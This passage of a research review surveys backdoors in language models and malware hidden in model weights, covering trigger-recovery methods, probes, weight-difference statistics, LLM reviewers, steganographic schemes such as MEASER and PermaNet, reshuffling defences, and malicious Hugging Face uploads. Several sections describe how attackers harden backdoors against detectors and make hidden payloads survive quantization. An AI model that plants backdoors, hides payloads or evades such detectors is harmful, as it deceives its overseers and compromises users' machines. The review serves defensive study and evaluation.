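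Searches guided by gradients don't need a list of candidate triggers, but they never recovered the trigger. These searches, which included the jailbreak method GCG, found jailbreaks instead. In a backdoored Qwen model that labelled requests as safe or unsafe, even 97% of random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking meant little.

Hughes and colleagues could separate most planted triggers from jailbreaks by also measuring how much a small change to the prompt alters the refusal signal's sensitivity to the weights. Planted triggers usually lowered this figure by at least a fifth, while most jailbreak-like tokens didn't. A defender can use this measurement to help sort candidate triggers, but has to come up with the candidates first.

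### Reading the model's internal activity

Recognising a triggered prompt is much easier than finding the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that simple probes on hidden states predicted when a sleeper agent was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%. (AUROC is the chance that a random case of misbehaviour gets a higher score than a random normal case, so guessing gives 50%.) Some of these probes were trained on pairs of generic contrasting prompts that didn't contain the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) likewise found internal features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly in models that switched from English to French or German when triggered.

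Such probes suit a company that monitors a model in use. They can't show in advance that a downloaded model has no backdoor, because they react only when a prompt contains the trigger. An attacker can also harden a backdoor against them. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) describes a hardened backdoor that defeated probes on the final layer in every model family its creators trained.

Haselhorst and colleagues use hidden states to audit a model before anyone relies on it. They take a clean public model and fine-tune it on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts, so that its hidden states match the suspect's. The training minimises

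average over prompts x of Σₗ ‖hₗ(clean model, x) − hₗ(suspect, x)‖²,

where hₗ is the hidden state at layer l. The clean model learns to imitate the suspect's ordinary behaviour. It doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, because the prompts contain no triggers. The defender then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and looks at the ones where they still disagree.

This can work even if the new prompts are only similar to the trigger. One test model quoted Voldemort to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 518 groups of ten prompts, the group that merely mentioned Harry Potter showed the largest disagreement. Across eight backdoored models, the rankings of the groups scored between 0.40 and 0.85, where 1 means the most relevant groups come first. A random order would score 0.16 to 0.31.

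The researchers had chosen by hand a few groups of prompts close to the triggers, which made the task easier. If a trigger is an arbitrary string, no prompts are close to it in meaning, so a general set of prompts is unlikely to lead a defender to it. The method also ranks the prompts for every model, even clean ones, so a person has to decide whether the top groups indicate a backdoor.

An attacker who trains against the method may be able to hide the backdoor and still keep some of its effect. In one variant tested by Haselhorst and colleagues, the trigger still worked 48% of the time, but the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, where someone reading only the top ten would miss it. The backdoor also activated on 8% of the prompts that should not have triggered it, which might give it away. They argue that such an attacker has to sacrifice the backdoor, but they tested only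 one backdoor and call the analysis preliminary.

### Reading the weights

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the trigger without running the suspect at all. The method needs the original model and a handful of clean fine-tuned copies of it. Let ΔW be the difference between the suspect's weights and a clean reference's in one block of the network, and let xₖ be the vector that represents token k when it reaches that block. The method computes

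σₖ = ‖ΔW xₖ‖.

If fine-tuning taught the model to watch for a token, the change in the weights should act unusually strongly on that token's vector. But all fine-tuning of the same model tends to affect the same tokens. Between two unrelated clean copies, the scores had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token with its own average μₖ and standard deviation sₖ among clean copies:

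zₖ = (σₖ − μₖ) / sₖ.

For example, a token that scores 12 in the suspect model and averages 12 in the clean copies gets z = 0. If a token scores 9 in the suspect model and averages 5 in the clean copies, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it gets z = 8. The method reports the token with the highest z in any of the early blocks it reads.

That token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar planted in two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. Khilar settled on the statistic before designing these triggers, so it wasn't tuned to them. But all the backdoors made the model agree with a user's wrong answer on one artificial task, and 12.5% of the training examples contained the trigger.

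An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the backdoor. Khilar added it to the training loss as a penalty, so that the model learned the backdoor while keeping the trigger's score low. The backdoor still worked every time, but the trigger no longer came first for either of the two designs tested, at any strength of penalty. In each of the eight penalised models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one block, but a defender who doesn't know the trigger can't tell which block that is. Listing the top token from every block would have caught all eight, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms this would cause. Keeping the backdoor outside the layers that the method reads, and disguising those layers, defeated the method in all 16 models.

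#### Language models as reviewers

A language model can also look for backdoors by reading a summary of how fine-tuning changed a model's weights. In *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?*, Bulut (2026) fine-tuned many copies of Gemma 3 270M, some with a backdoor that made generated code send its web requests to a different host. A script summarized each copy's weight changes on one page, listing the most affected tokens. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra read this page and a short description of what the fine-tuning was for, then judged whether the copy did anything beyond that purpose that mattered for security.

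The reviewer flagged 40 of 47 backdoored copies, correctly describing the planted change in each, and 7 of 320 clean copies. A simple script that read the same pages also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored copies, but it flagged 26 clean ones. The reviewer found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, a common type of add-on weights from parameter-efficient fine-tuning.

Running the model worked better. Bulut gave the same reviewer a page comparing the next-token probabilities of the original and the copy on six ordinary tasks, and the reviewer then found 46 of the 47 backdoors, and 41 of the 48 in adapters. None of the tasks contained the trigger, but fine-tuning had made the attacker's host name more likely even without it.

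Bulut didn't test an attacker who tries to remove that trace, but Petrowitsch and colleagues did. They penalised a model during fine-tuning for giving the backdoor's words any extra probability on clean inputs. This hid the backdoor from comparisons of outputs and of hidden states, but not from comparisons of weights. Reordering the hidden units hid it from comparisons of weights, but not from the other two. No single method worked against both attacks.

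Zeng and colleagues tested whether AI agents could find the researchers' own Lazarus edits, which change fewer than ten neurons. Claude Opus 5.5 classified 96 of 103 untouched models as clean, but it did the same for 47 of 114 edited models. The researchers also tested an automatic detector based on an analysis of how a language model had spotted the edits. In a separate test, it found 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. All the edited models were variants of three originals, so the detector may work less well on other models.

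### False alarms

These are the results for which researchers counted both backdoored and clean models, along with the scanner's result for insecure code:

| Method | Backdoored models found | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, fixed reply | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner, insecure code | 5 of 6 | not reported |
| Bulut's reviewer, summary of weights | 40 of 47 | 7 of 320 |
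| Bulut's reviewer, comparison of outputs | 46 of 47 | 1 of 160 |
| Zeng and colleagues' automatic detector | 32 of 35 | 3 of 31 |

Even a small false-alarm rate is a serious problem on a large model hub. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a hub has one million models and that 0.1% of them have a backdoor. A scanner detects 87.8% of the backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones:

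- true alarms: 1,000 × 0.878 = 878
- false alarms: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990

Only about 8% of the flagged models would have a backdoor. This result depends heavily on the 0.1% and 1% figures, which nobody has measured.

Microsoft's test included 13 clean models, too few to say much about the real false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.055). To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need to scan 299 clean models without a false alarm. In the example above, true alarms would outnumber false ones only if the rate were below about 0.09%, and showing that would take about 3,400 clean models.

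The clean models also have to resemble what people upload. Bulut's 320 clean models show with 95% confidence that the reviewer's false-alarm rate is below 4.1%, but only for one small model fine-tuned with one recipe. Changing the recipe can greatly affect false alarms. Khilar's method flagged two of six clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, and flagged none once Khilar rescaled the weight changes to a standard size.

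A scanner's labels can also make its false-alarm rate look better than it is. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) reports a scanner that labelled four of five backdoored files "backdoored" and labelled the fifth, along with all 17 clean files, "suspicious". The scanner had no false alarms if only "backdoored" counts as an alarm, even though it cleared none of the clean files.

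An alarm is easier to check when the scanner reports a phrase, because someone can try it. But a phrase can bring out bad behaviour without anyone having planted it, as with the jailbreaks in ToxScreen. A scanner can also report a real trigger phrase in a harmless model. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts as their backdoored models, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One of their weight-based methods ranked the trigger just as high in the controls, so a high rank meant that the model had learned to recognise the phrase, not necessarily that it had a backdoor.

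### Removing a backdoor

A defender might try to remove a backdoor without finding the trigger, by training the model further on clean data. This is unreliable, since it failed in *Sleeper Agents* but almost eliminated Sanderson and colleagues' backdoor.

Targeted latent adversarial training searches for small changes to a model's hidden states that would make the model misbehave, then trains it to behave properly despite them. The defender has to specify the unwanted behaviour but doesn't have to guess the trigger, because any trigger has to act through the hidden states. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, this improved backdoor removal in the models researchers tested.

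Pruning, which deletes parts of the network, relies on the assumption that a backdoor occupies a smaller area than the model's general abilities. Hughes and colleagues found this partly true for backdoors that disable refusals. Deleting half of the attention heads cut the average attack success rate from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half of the feed-forward layers cut it to 7%. The models also lost about a quarter of their MMLU score, a heavy loss for anyone who wants to use them. The assumption failed for backdoors that make answers negative in tone. After the most severe pruning, their success rate rose from 46% to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU fell to the level of guessing. Some of that rise may be an artefact if the judge misclassified the damaged models' text as negative.

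Other proposals try to exploit the backdoor itself. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) plants a known backdoor, then uses the internal mechanisms the two backdoors share to remove the unknown one. *From Poisoned to Aware* trains a poisoned model to state its own trigger. Knowing the trigger seems to help. In Khilar's models, a small edit to the weights based on the recovered trigger token removed the backdoor, while every alternative Khilar tried failed.

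#### Whether the backdoor is gone

A low success rate after treatment doesn't prove that a backdoor is gone, as the adversarial training in *Sleeper Agents* showed. Even a test with the original trigger can miss a backdoor, because backdoors often respond to other phrases too. In Bullwinkel and colleagues' smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could also activate backdoors. One of Hughes and colleagues' models had learned to respond to phrases about Joe Biden, but it also responded to phrases about Donald Trump and Barack Obama, up to 97% of the time.

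A trace in the weights doesn't reliably show whether a backdoor works. Khilar's method still identified the trigger of a model whose backdoor no longer worked. Restoring all the weights that the method reads to their original values erased the trace, but the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time. Similarly, *LLM Forensics* found that the hidden-state features that best detect a trigger don't necessarily control the behaviour. Suppressing a feature and then testing the model with the trigger is therefore better evidence than watching the feature disappear.

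A more demanding check is to poison the treated model again. If a few examples restore the backdoor much faster than they would plant it in a clean model, the backdoor was only dormant. Sanderson and colleagues tried to revive a suppressed backdoor with later poison and failed. Such checks require knowing the trigger and the planted behaviour, which researchers know but a company that has treated a suspicious download does not.

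### From planted backdoors to unknown ones

Tests on planted backdoors are good at exposing weak methods. If gradient-guided search can't recover a one-word trigger that researchers planted in the ordinary way, it is unlikely to find a subtler one. Success is harder to interpret because a detection rate depends on which backdoors the researchers chose to plant.

In Bulut's experiments, the detection rate depended heavily on the kind of backdoor. The reviewer found 40 of 47 backdoors of the kind the summary page was designed to reveal. It found 14 of 16 that sent requests to a new destination, 6 of 15 that added an extra request, and none of 12 that changed one character of the host name. Bulut then had another language model, Gemini 4 Argon, propose new kinds of backdoor, and the reviewer found 2 of 16. That sample is too small for a firm estimate, but it is probably a better guide to unknown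 backdoors than the 40 of 47. Similarly, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out a trigger from a model's internals when they already knew the harmful action. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

Most of the tests use fixed phrases as triggers, but an attacker has many other options. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) describes backdoors that respond to who is speaking, and cites others whose trigger is spread over several turns of a conversation. One of Hughes and colleagues' backdoors has no inserted trigger, and makes the model negative about a certain public figure whenever that person comes up. A search through tokens won't find it unless the defender already suspects the name. Hughes and colleagues think the most dangerous triggers would depend on the model's awareness of its situation, and their benchmark doesn't cover such triggers.

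Another gap in the tests is the range of model sizes. Khilar's main results come from models with fewer than 500 million parameters, and those of Haselhorst and colleagues come from models with 7 to 9 billion. Khilar also cites a detector for poisoned adapters whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on one with 7 billion.

Tests are more informative when researchers fix their method before they see the test models, as Khilar and Bulut largely did, and when someone else chooses the backdoors. But such tests still don't cover attackers who adapt to the method. Even without a provably undetectable backdoor, an attacker can run a published detector on a model before uploading it and adjust the weights until the detector finds nothing.

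## Experiments on data hidden in model weights

A file hidden in a model's weights is useful to an attacker only if it can be extracted intact. A malicious program of 100 kilobytes has 800,000 bits, so an error rate of 0.1% would corrupt 800 of them, probably enough to stop the program from running. Experiments on hidden data measure how much data a model can hold, whether the data survives later changes to the weights, and how much hiding it degrades the model's performance. Improving one of these usually makes another worse.

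### Why weights have room for data

Model files usually store weights more precisely than the model needs. In a common 16-bit format, neighbouring values near 0.437 are about 0.00024 apart. Overwriting the four least significant bits of a weight of that size changes it by at most 0.0037, which is less than 1%. Seven billion weights with four spare bits each could hold 3.5 gigabytes, enough for 35,000 programs of 100 kilobytes each.

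Liu, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *StegoNet*, measured how much data could be hidden in image classifiers that used 32 bits per weight. In AlexNet, which has 61 million weights, they could overwrite 21 of the 32 bits in each weight without losing accuracy. That left room for 152 megabytes of data in a 227-megabyte model. *Steganographic Capacity of Deep Learning Models* (2023) reports large capacities even when the attacker overwrites the lowest bits of every weight without first looking for unimportant weights. It concludes that any model that uses many bits per weight inherently has room for hidden data.

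Tan and colleagues altered language models one layer at a time and found that, in most layers, they could change about ten of each weight's 16 bits before performance fell sharply. Fluency usually declined first. Some damaged models could no longer write proper sentences but still answered questions correctly, so a multiple-choice benchmark could miss the loss of fluency. Others wrote fluently but got the facts wrong.

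Quantization removes most of the spare precision. Tan and colleagues could use only one bit per weight in models that were already in 4-bit form, and three in 8-bit models. From these limits, they calculate capacities of 25% and 37.5% of the model's size, which are too high because they assume that an attacker can use every layer at once. In their own tests, altering a whole quantized model did serious damage even at one bit per weight. One layer of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model would hold about 25 megabytes at one bit per weight, or less after error correction, which is still far more than most malware needs.

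### From StegoNet to MaleficNet

Song and colleagues first hid data in weights in 2017, to smuggle out a model's training data. In StegoNet, Liu and colleagues applied the idea to malware. They hid 16 real malicious programs, from 0.02 to 12.75 megabytes, in 13 image classifiers using four methods, which gave 836 altered models.

Hiding a program in the weights barely affected the accuracy of large models. With the 12.75-megabyte program in its lowest bits, ResNet-50 classified 74.7% of images correctly, compared with 75.2% before. But small compressed models lost nearly all their accuracy. MobileNet, which takes up 4.2 megabytes and has 8-bit weights, fell from 70.9% to 0.2% with a program of only 0.36 megabytes.

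Liu and colleagues had better results with compressed models when they held the hidden data fixed and retrained the other weights. MobileNet's accuracy was then 66.7% with a 0.59-megabyte program, but only 0.7% with a 3.35-megabyte one. Another method used the signs of existing weights, positive for 0 and negative for 1, and preserved accuracy whenever the program fitted. But it can store at most one bit per weight, and Wood and Stringer point out that the extraction code needs a list of positions made for that payload.

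Antivirus software rarely detected the hidden programs. When Liu and colleagues submitted six of the malicious programs as ordinary files, between 62% and 92% of 37 antivirus engines detected each one. Once the programs were inside a model's weights, at most one engine detected each one.

Later work mainly increased the amount of data that could be hidden. *EvilModel* (2021) put 36.9 megabytes of malware into a 178-megabyte version of AlexNet, reducing its accuracy by about 1%. In the follow-up, *EvilModel 2.0* (Wang and colleagues, 2021), the hidden data could make up as much as 48.52% of a model. *NeuPerm* (Gilkarov and Dubin, 2025) reports that almost half of the image models in that study could carry such loads without losing performance, compared with a limit of about 15% for StegoNet.

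These methods all rely on the weights staying exactly as the attacker left them. Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues introduced MaleficNet in 2022 and extended it in *Do You Trust Your Model?* (2024). It stores less data so that the data can survive changes to the weights, spreading each bit over many weights and adding an error-correcting code.

An attacker could use a simpler scheme, storing each bit five times and taking a majority vote. If each copy has an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the vote is wrong 0.9% of the time, but the payload takes up five times as much room. A 100-kilobyte program would still have about 7,000 wrong bits, so a real attack needs a much stronger error-correcting code. MaleficNet's payloads survived added noise, fine-tuning and pruning in its inventors' tests.

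### MEASER on language models

Tan and colleagues designed MEASER to survive the changes that users commonly make to language models. They tested it on Qwen3-4B, ChatGLM3-6B and the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2, with 12 malicious programs of up to 1.88 megabytes. After hiding the programs, they quantized each model in four ways, one at 8 bits and three at 4 bits, and separately fine-tuned it with two parameter-efficient methods. They counted an attack as successful only if the bit error rate, the share of recovered bits that were wrong, was exactly zero. Random bits would give a rate of about 0.5.

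These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model:

| Method | Errors, model unchanged | Errors, 8-bit quantization | Errors, 4-bit GGUF quantization | Errors, LoRA fine-tuning | "Stealth rate", model unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overwriting the lowest bits | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 99.3% |
| FREEZER | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 99.3% |
| MaleficNet | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.15% |
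| MEASER | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 99.8% |

MEASER's payloads were recovered without errors in every test on all four models. The LoRA result is informative about whether payloads survive fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning covered the weights that held the payload. The other fine-tuning method, P-tuning, didn't really test survival because it doesn't change the original weights, and every hiding method scored 0.00 after it. Tan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning that retrains all of a model's weights.

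What they call the stealth rate measures how little the model's performance changed:

stealth rate = 1 − max(relative change in accuracy, relative change in 1/perplexity).

If perplexity rises from p to p′, the second change is 1 − p/p′. A stealth rate of 99.8% means that perplexity rose by no more than about 0.2%. The change in accuracy can't explain MaleficNet's rate of 0.15%, because even a model that guesses gets some multiple-choice questions right. That rate corresponds to a perplexity about 670 times the original's, so those models were useless.

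The comparison may be unfair to MaleficNet, because Tan and colleagues joined all 12 programs together and embedded them repeatedly when they measured performance. A real attacker would normally hide one program once. The result shows that MaleficNet can't carry that much data, but a single small program might reduce the model's performance much less.

Studies disagree about whether quantization stops MaleficNet. Gilkarov and Dubin write that it seems to, though they note that MaleficNet's inventors suggested this without testing it. Tan and colleagues found that MaleficNet survived all four kinds of quantization they tested, but its payload had already made those models unusable. Nobody has shown whether a payload faint enough to leave the model usable would also survive.

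MEASER is no better than older methods at avoiding malware scanners. Tan and colleagues tested six hiding methods in four models with VirusTotal, which combines many antivirus engines, and with three scanners that Hugging Face runs on uploaded models. None of the scanners flagged any method in any model, as expected from StegoNet's antivirus results in 2020. In an unchanged Llama model, MEASER's stealth rate is also only half a percentage point better than that of simple overwriting. Its main contribution is to combine this stealth with survival of the hidden data.

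### Hiding data in the order of the weights

Wood and Stringer's method, PermaNet, hides data in the order of a layer's internal units. The attacker chooses an order that represents a message. The recipient reads the message by comparing that order with a reference order, which both sides can work out from the weights.

A matrix with n distinct rows has n! possible orders, so it can hold

⌊log₂ n!⌋ bits,

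where the brackets mean rounding down. Four rows have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Since log₂ 24 is about 4.58, they hold 4 bits, which is enough to distinguish 16 messages. Capacity grows faster than the number of rows. Eight rows have 40,320 orders and hold 15 bits.

In Mistral 7B, each of the 32 layers has 14,336 internal units in its feed-forward block, and their order can hold 177,267 bits, or about 22 kilobytes. An attacker can also reorder the 4,096 dimensions of the hidden state, provided that every layer uses the same new order, which adds 43,250 bits. The total is

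32 × 177,267 + 43,250 = 5,715,794 bits,

or about 714 kilobytes. This is roughly 0.005% of the model's size, a tiny share compared with EvilModel 2.0's 48.52%, but nine of the 12 programs in the MEASER experiments would fit.

Models with many experts (separate feed-forward blocks, only a few of which the model uses for each token) can hold more hidden data, because each expert can have its own order. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b could hold 2.78 megabytes, enough for any one of the 12 programs. The 120-billion-parameter version could hold 16.7 megabytes, more than the 12.0 megabytes of Llama 3.1 405B, which has over three times as many parameters.

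Wood and Stringer hid a harmless animated image in the weights of Mistral 7B, padded to 714,470 bytes to fill the model's full capacity for hidden data, and recovered it perfectly. Because of rounding, the altered model's predictions differed from the original's about as much as an 8-bit quantized copy's did. When the researchers ran a smaller model, TinyLlama, in 32-bit arithmetic, the altered version's most likely next token matched the original's at 100.00% of positions.

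PermaNet is much more fragile than MEASER. Wood and Stringer acknowledge that its messages don't survive quantization or pruning, because the recipient can no longer work out the reference order once the values have changed. They also acknowledge that this limits how far hidden malware could spread.

### Removing hidden data without finding it

Random reshuffling, the defence that Wood and Stringer propose against PermaNet, can also destroy data hidden by older methods, because the extraction code for those methods reads the data from particular places.

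Gilkarov and Dubin were the first to apply this defense to a language model. Their method, NeuPerm, shuffles the units of each feed-forward block and the attention heads, which moves about 60% of the weights in Llama-3.2-1B. They used MaleficNet to hide nine malicious programs in the model, one at a time, and measured each payload's signal-to-noise ratio. MaleficNet can't recover a payload when this ratio is below 1. NeuPerm reduced it from between 6.9 and 7.8 to below zero in all nine cases. Adding random noise to the weights prevented recovery only when there was enough noise to destroy the model.

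The evidence that NeuPerm leaves the language model undamaged is weaker. The model scored 18.09 on a reading-comprehension test before the shuffle and 18.01 after it, but adding a moderate amount of random noise raised its average score to 22.0. Since damage can raise the score on this test, a nearly unchanged score doesn't rule out damage. The prediction comparisons by Wood and Stringer are better evidence that shuffling is harmless.

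#### Why a partial shuffle isn't enough

Gilkarov and Dubin also argue mathematically that if each of L hidden bits stays in place with probability at most d, and the bits move independently, a payload without error correction survives with probability at most dᴸ. Even if d is 0.99, a 1,000-bit payload survives with probability at most about 0.00004. But weights in the same row or attention head move together, so the bits aren't independent, and the true probability can be much higher.

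In TinyLlama, NeuPerm reorders the attention weights as just four blocks. They have only 24 possible orders, six of which leave the first block where it was, so a small payload entirely within that block should survive 25% of the time. NeuPerm also never moves the token embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, so it can't affect anything hidden there. Gilkarov and Dubin acknowledge that a payload small enough to fit in the unmoved weights would escape.

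The full reordering that Wood and Stringer propose also shuffles the dimensions of the hidden state consistently through every layer, which moves the embeddings along with everything else. It uses only shuffles that leave no item in its original place. They compared it with NeuPerm on TinyLlama, hiding data in one matrix at a time and running 100 trials for each combination. These are the shares of trials in which the shuffle destroyed the payload:

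| Hiding method | Embeddings, NeuPerm | Feed-forward, NeuPerm | Attention, NeuPerm | All three places, full reordering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaleficNet, small payload | 0% | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| Lowest bits, small payload | 0% | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| Lowest bits, large payload | 0% | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Weight signs | 0% | 100% | 98% | 100% |

To erase PermaNet's own messages, a defender has to shuffle the internal units of each feed-forward block as well as the hidden-state dimensions, because PermaNet can store data in the order of either. After both shuffles, the animated image hidden in Mistral 7B could no longer be recovered.

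#### Whether reordering would stop MEASER

Wood and Stringer say that full reordering disrupts every known attack in the literature, but they didn't test MEASER or mention it in their paper. Full reordering should disrupt MEASER in principle, because MEASER's extraction code reads the payload from recorded positions and the shuffle moves every weight. MEASER's error correction handles small changes to the weights' values, which is a different problem from reading the wrong weights. Nobody has reported the experiment, and it is the most useful one missing from this research because MEASER has the best results on language models.

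Tan and colleagues did test a different removal method, replacing the lowest bits of all the weights with random ones, but found that it couldn't remove their payloads without making the model useless. Reordering avoids this trade-off because it keeps every weight's value.

An attacker might eventually find a way around reordering. *Find the Lady* presents a method for restoring the original order of shuffled units. It is meant to protect watermarks, the data that a model's owner hides in the weights to prove ownership. Yakushev, Abud and colleagues (2026) are also trying to make watermarks survive reordering. A malware author could borrow such techniques, but the extraction code would then need some record of the original order and would be larger and easier to notice.

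Reordering also has practical drawbacks. The defender needs a tool written for the model's architecture. For the gpt-oss models, Wood and Stringer had to add steps that shuffle the experts and the attention heads. The shuffled file no longer matches the publisher's checksum, so anyone verifying a download has to do it before reordering. Earlier reordering methods were narrower in scope, and the one in *Defending against Stegomalware in Deep Neural Networks with Permutation Symmetry* (Torpmann-Hagen, Riegler and colleagues, 2025) doesn't cover language models.

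### Looking for hidden data with statistics

A defender may still want to know whether a model contains hidden data, for example to report its publisher. Steganalysis is the statistical detection of patterns that hidden data leaves in the weights. In earlier work, Gilkarov and Dubin trained classifiers to detect payloads in the lowest bits of a model's weights. They report that the classifiers also detected MaleficNet, which wasn't in the training data, but describe the training as complex and tied to a particular attack.

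The same kind of detector failed against MEASER, even when Tan and colleagues altered the weights as little as the method allows. They attribute the failure to the way MEASER spreads its signal and to its use of large weights, where small changes are harder to notice. They also argue that calculating many statistical features over billions of weights takes too much computation. This is less of a problem for simple statistics, which require only one pass through the file.

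The greater difficulty is that a small payload barely affects the statistics of a large model. Suppose that half of the lowest bits in a clean model with 7 billion weights are ones, and that an attacker overwrites 800,000 of them with a program in which only 45% are ones. The share of ones in the whole model then falls by

800,000 × 0.05 / 7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0000057.

Random variation between clean models would be about 0.0000060, so a test on the whole model would show nothing unusual. Within the 800,000 altered weights, the same bias would be about 89 times the random variation. A defender could find the payload by testing the model in blocks, but only if it is stored in one place. An attacker can defeat this test by scattering the bits, or by encrypting the program so that half of its bits are ones.

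Detecting PermaNet is harder still, because reordering doesn't change the values of the weights. With four rows, the method uses 16 of the 24 possible orders, so a defender who knows the reference order could rule out a message in a model with one of the other eight. But two-thirds of the time, an honest publisher's model would also have one of the 16 orders and fail this check. Wood and Stringer argue that if the attacker derives the reference order from a secret key, the message looks exactly like a random order and no statistical test can detect it. This assumes that ordinary training doesn't favour any particular order. They know of no such preference but haven't proved that none exists.

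If a model is supposed to be an exact copy of one the defender already has and trusts, comparing the two files reveals a reordering or any other change. The comparison is much less useful when the publisher says the model is a new fine-tuned version, because legitimate fine-tuning also changes the weights.

### Extracting the data

All of these attacks need a loader to extract the hidden data. A safe file format removes one place where an attacker can put the loader, but it doesn't keep the hidden data out. Wood and Stringer, for example, recovered their animated image from a safetensors file. Someone who loads such a file with trusted software is safe from the payload as long as nothing else on the machine extracts it, but Wood and Stringer note that the extraction code could arrive separately from the model.

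Hiding malware in model weights is most useful to an attacker when the victim's computer is cut off from the internet. Ordinary malware often starts with a small program that downloads the rest, which is impossible on an isolated machine. Liu and colleagues designed StegoNet for this situation, so it hides the whole malicious program inside the model. The victim still has to accept some code along with the weights, and an organisation careful enough to isolate its computers may also refuse to run a stranger's code.

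*Deep Dive into the Abuse of DL APIs* (2026) argues that many methods of hiding malware in models are becoming less effective as the AI ecosystem matures. It studies how attackers can instead build malware from legitimate functions of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, without hiding a separate program in the weights.

Tan and colleagues recommend monitoring what a model does to the computer while it loads, and blocking suspicious requests to the operating system. They propose this because the scanners they tried look for known malicious patterns in files and missed their loader. Nobody in these studies has measured how well such monitoring works, but it doesn't depend on how the attacker hid the data. A program recovered from the weights has to open files, start processes or use the network to do harm, and loading a model normally requires very little of that.

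## What has been found in released models and on model-sharing sites

The malicious models that security companies have caught on Hugging Face are much cruder than the ones researchers build. The best-documented ones use file formats that can run code on loading, a problem older than today's language models. They don't contain a trained-in backdoor or a program hidden in the weights. Models without refusals are easy to find because their publishers advertise them. There is very little public evidence of trained-in backdoors, deliberately poisoned training data or payloads inside the weights.

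### Files that run code

Pickle is Python's general method for saving objects to disk. Because a Python object can be almost anything, a pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding one. An instruction can make the loading program call a named function with given inputs. These functions assemble blocks of weights in an ordinary model file, but a malicious file can call one that starts a program on the user's computer before the user types a prompt. A safetensors file contains no such instructions.

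Formats other than pickle are also risky. JFrog's *Data Scientists Targeted by Malicious Hugging Face ML Models with Silent Backdoor* explains that a model saved with Keras, part of the TensorFlow library, can include a "Lambda layer" that holds code written by the publisher. TensorFlow's loader would run that code. Hugging Face's own loading library avoids this by accepting only the weights from TensorFlow models.

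The software that reads a model file can also create a risk that the file format doesn't have. GGUF files store the model's weights along with a chat template, a text pattern that arranges a conversation into the form the model expects. In 2024, researchers found that llama_cpp_python, a popular package for running these files, processed the templates without restricting what they could do. A malicious template could therefore run commands on the user's machine. The developers fixed the flaw, known as CVE-2024-34359, and its discovery doesn't show that anyone exploited it.

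### Malicious uploads

In early 2024, the software-security company JFrog described a model called goober2, which a new user named baller423 had uploaded to Hugging Face. Loading its pickle file opened a reverse shell, in which the victim's computer connects to the attacker's and accepts commands from it. This would have given the attacker full control of the machine.

JFrog couldn't establish who made the model, but the address in the file belonged to a South Korean research network, which suggested that researchers had made it. A nearly identical model soon appeared under the name star23, with a description telling people not to download it. JFrog then set up a decoy computer with fake passwords and let it connect to the attacker's server. No commands arrived, and the connection ended after a day. But users reported another of star23's models as dangerous, which JFrog took as a sign that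 some had fallen victim to it. Hugging Face blocked that model after several reports.

JFrog found about 100 malicious models. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* reports that about 20% opened a reverse shell and that 95% were in formats used by PyTorch, the library most closely associated with pickle files. It's less clear how many were real attacks. JFrog wrote that its count included only models with "real, harmful payloads", but it also wrote that most "malicious" payloads came from researchers or people hunting for bug bounties. One of its examples only opened the calculator on a Mac. According to TNN Support's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices*, JFrog later told reporters that 10 of the models were "truly malicious".

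In a much larger scan, the security company Protect AI, which scans uploads for Hugging Face, checked 1.41 million repositories and reported in April 2025 that it had found about 352,000 "unsafe/suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. If each model had its own repository, roughly 3.7% of the repositories had issues. The share of malicious models may be lower, because a scanner can flag a file for being able to run code even if the code is harmless. Protect AI and JFrog both sell security products, so they have a commercial interest in reporting large numbers.

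In February 2025, another security company, ReversingLabs, found two more models that opened reverse shells. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* quotes a ReversingLabs researcher who thought they looked more like a test of a new attack method than a real attack. One was called "ballr7", a name much like those of the models JFrog had found a year earlier. The same group of experimenters may be responsible for two of the best-known discoveries.

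These cases still show that a stranger can upload a working attack and that people will load it, but they are weak evidence of how often criminals do this. A scan counts files, while the number of victims also depends on how many people loaded each file and whether an attacker was listening for the connection it opened.

#### Payloads inside the weights

The code that opened goober2's reverse shell was in the same file as the weights, but among the pickle instructions, where a scanner can read it. This upload and the others described above fit Wood and Stringer's statement that real attacks have typically kept their payloads outside the weights.

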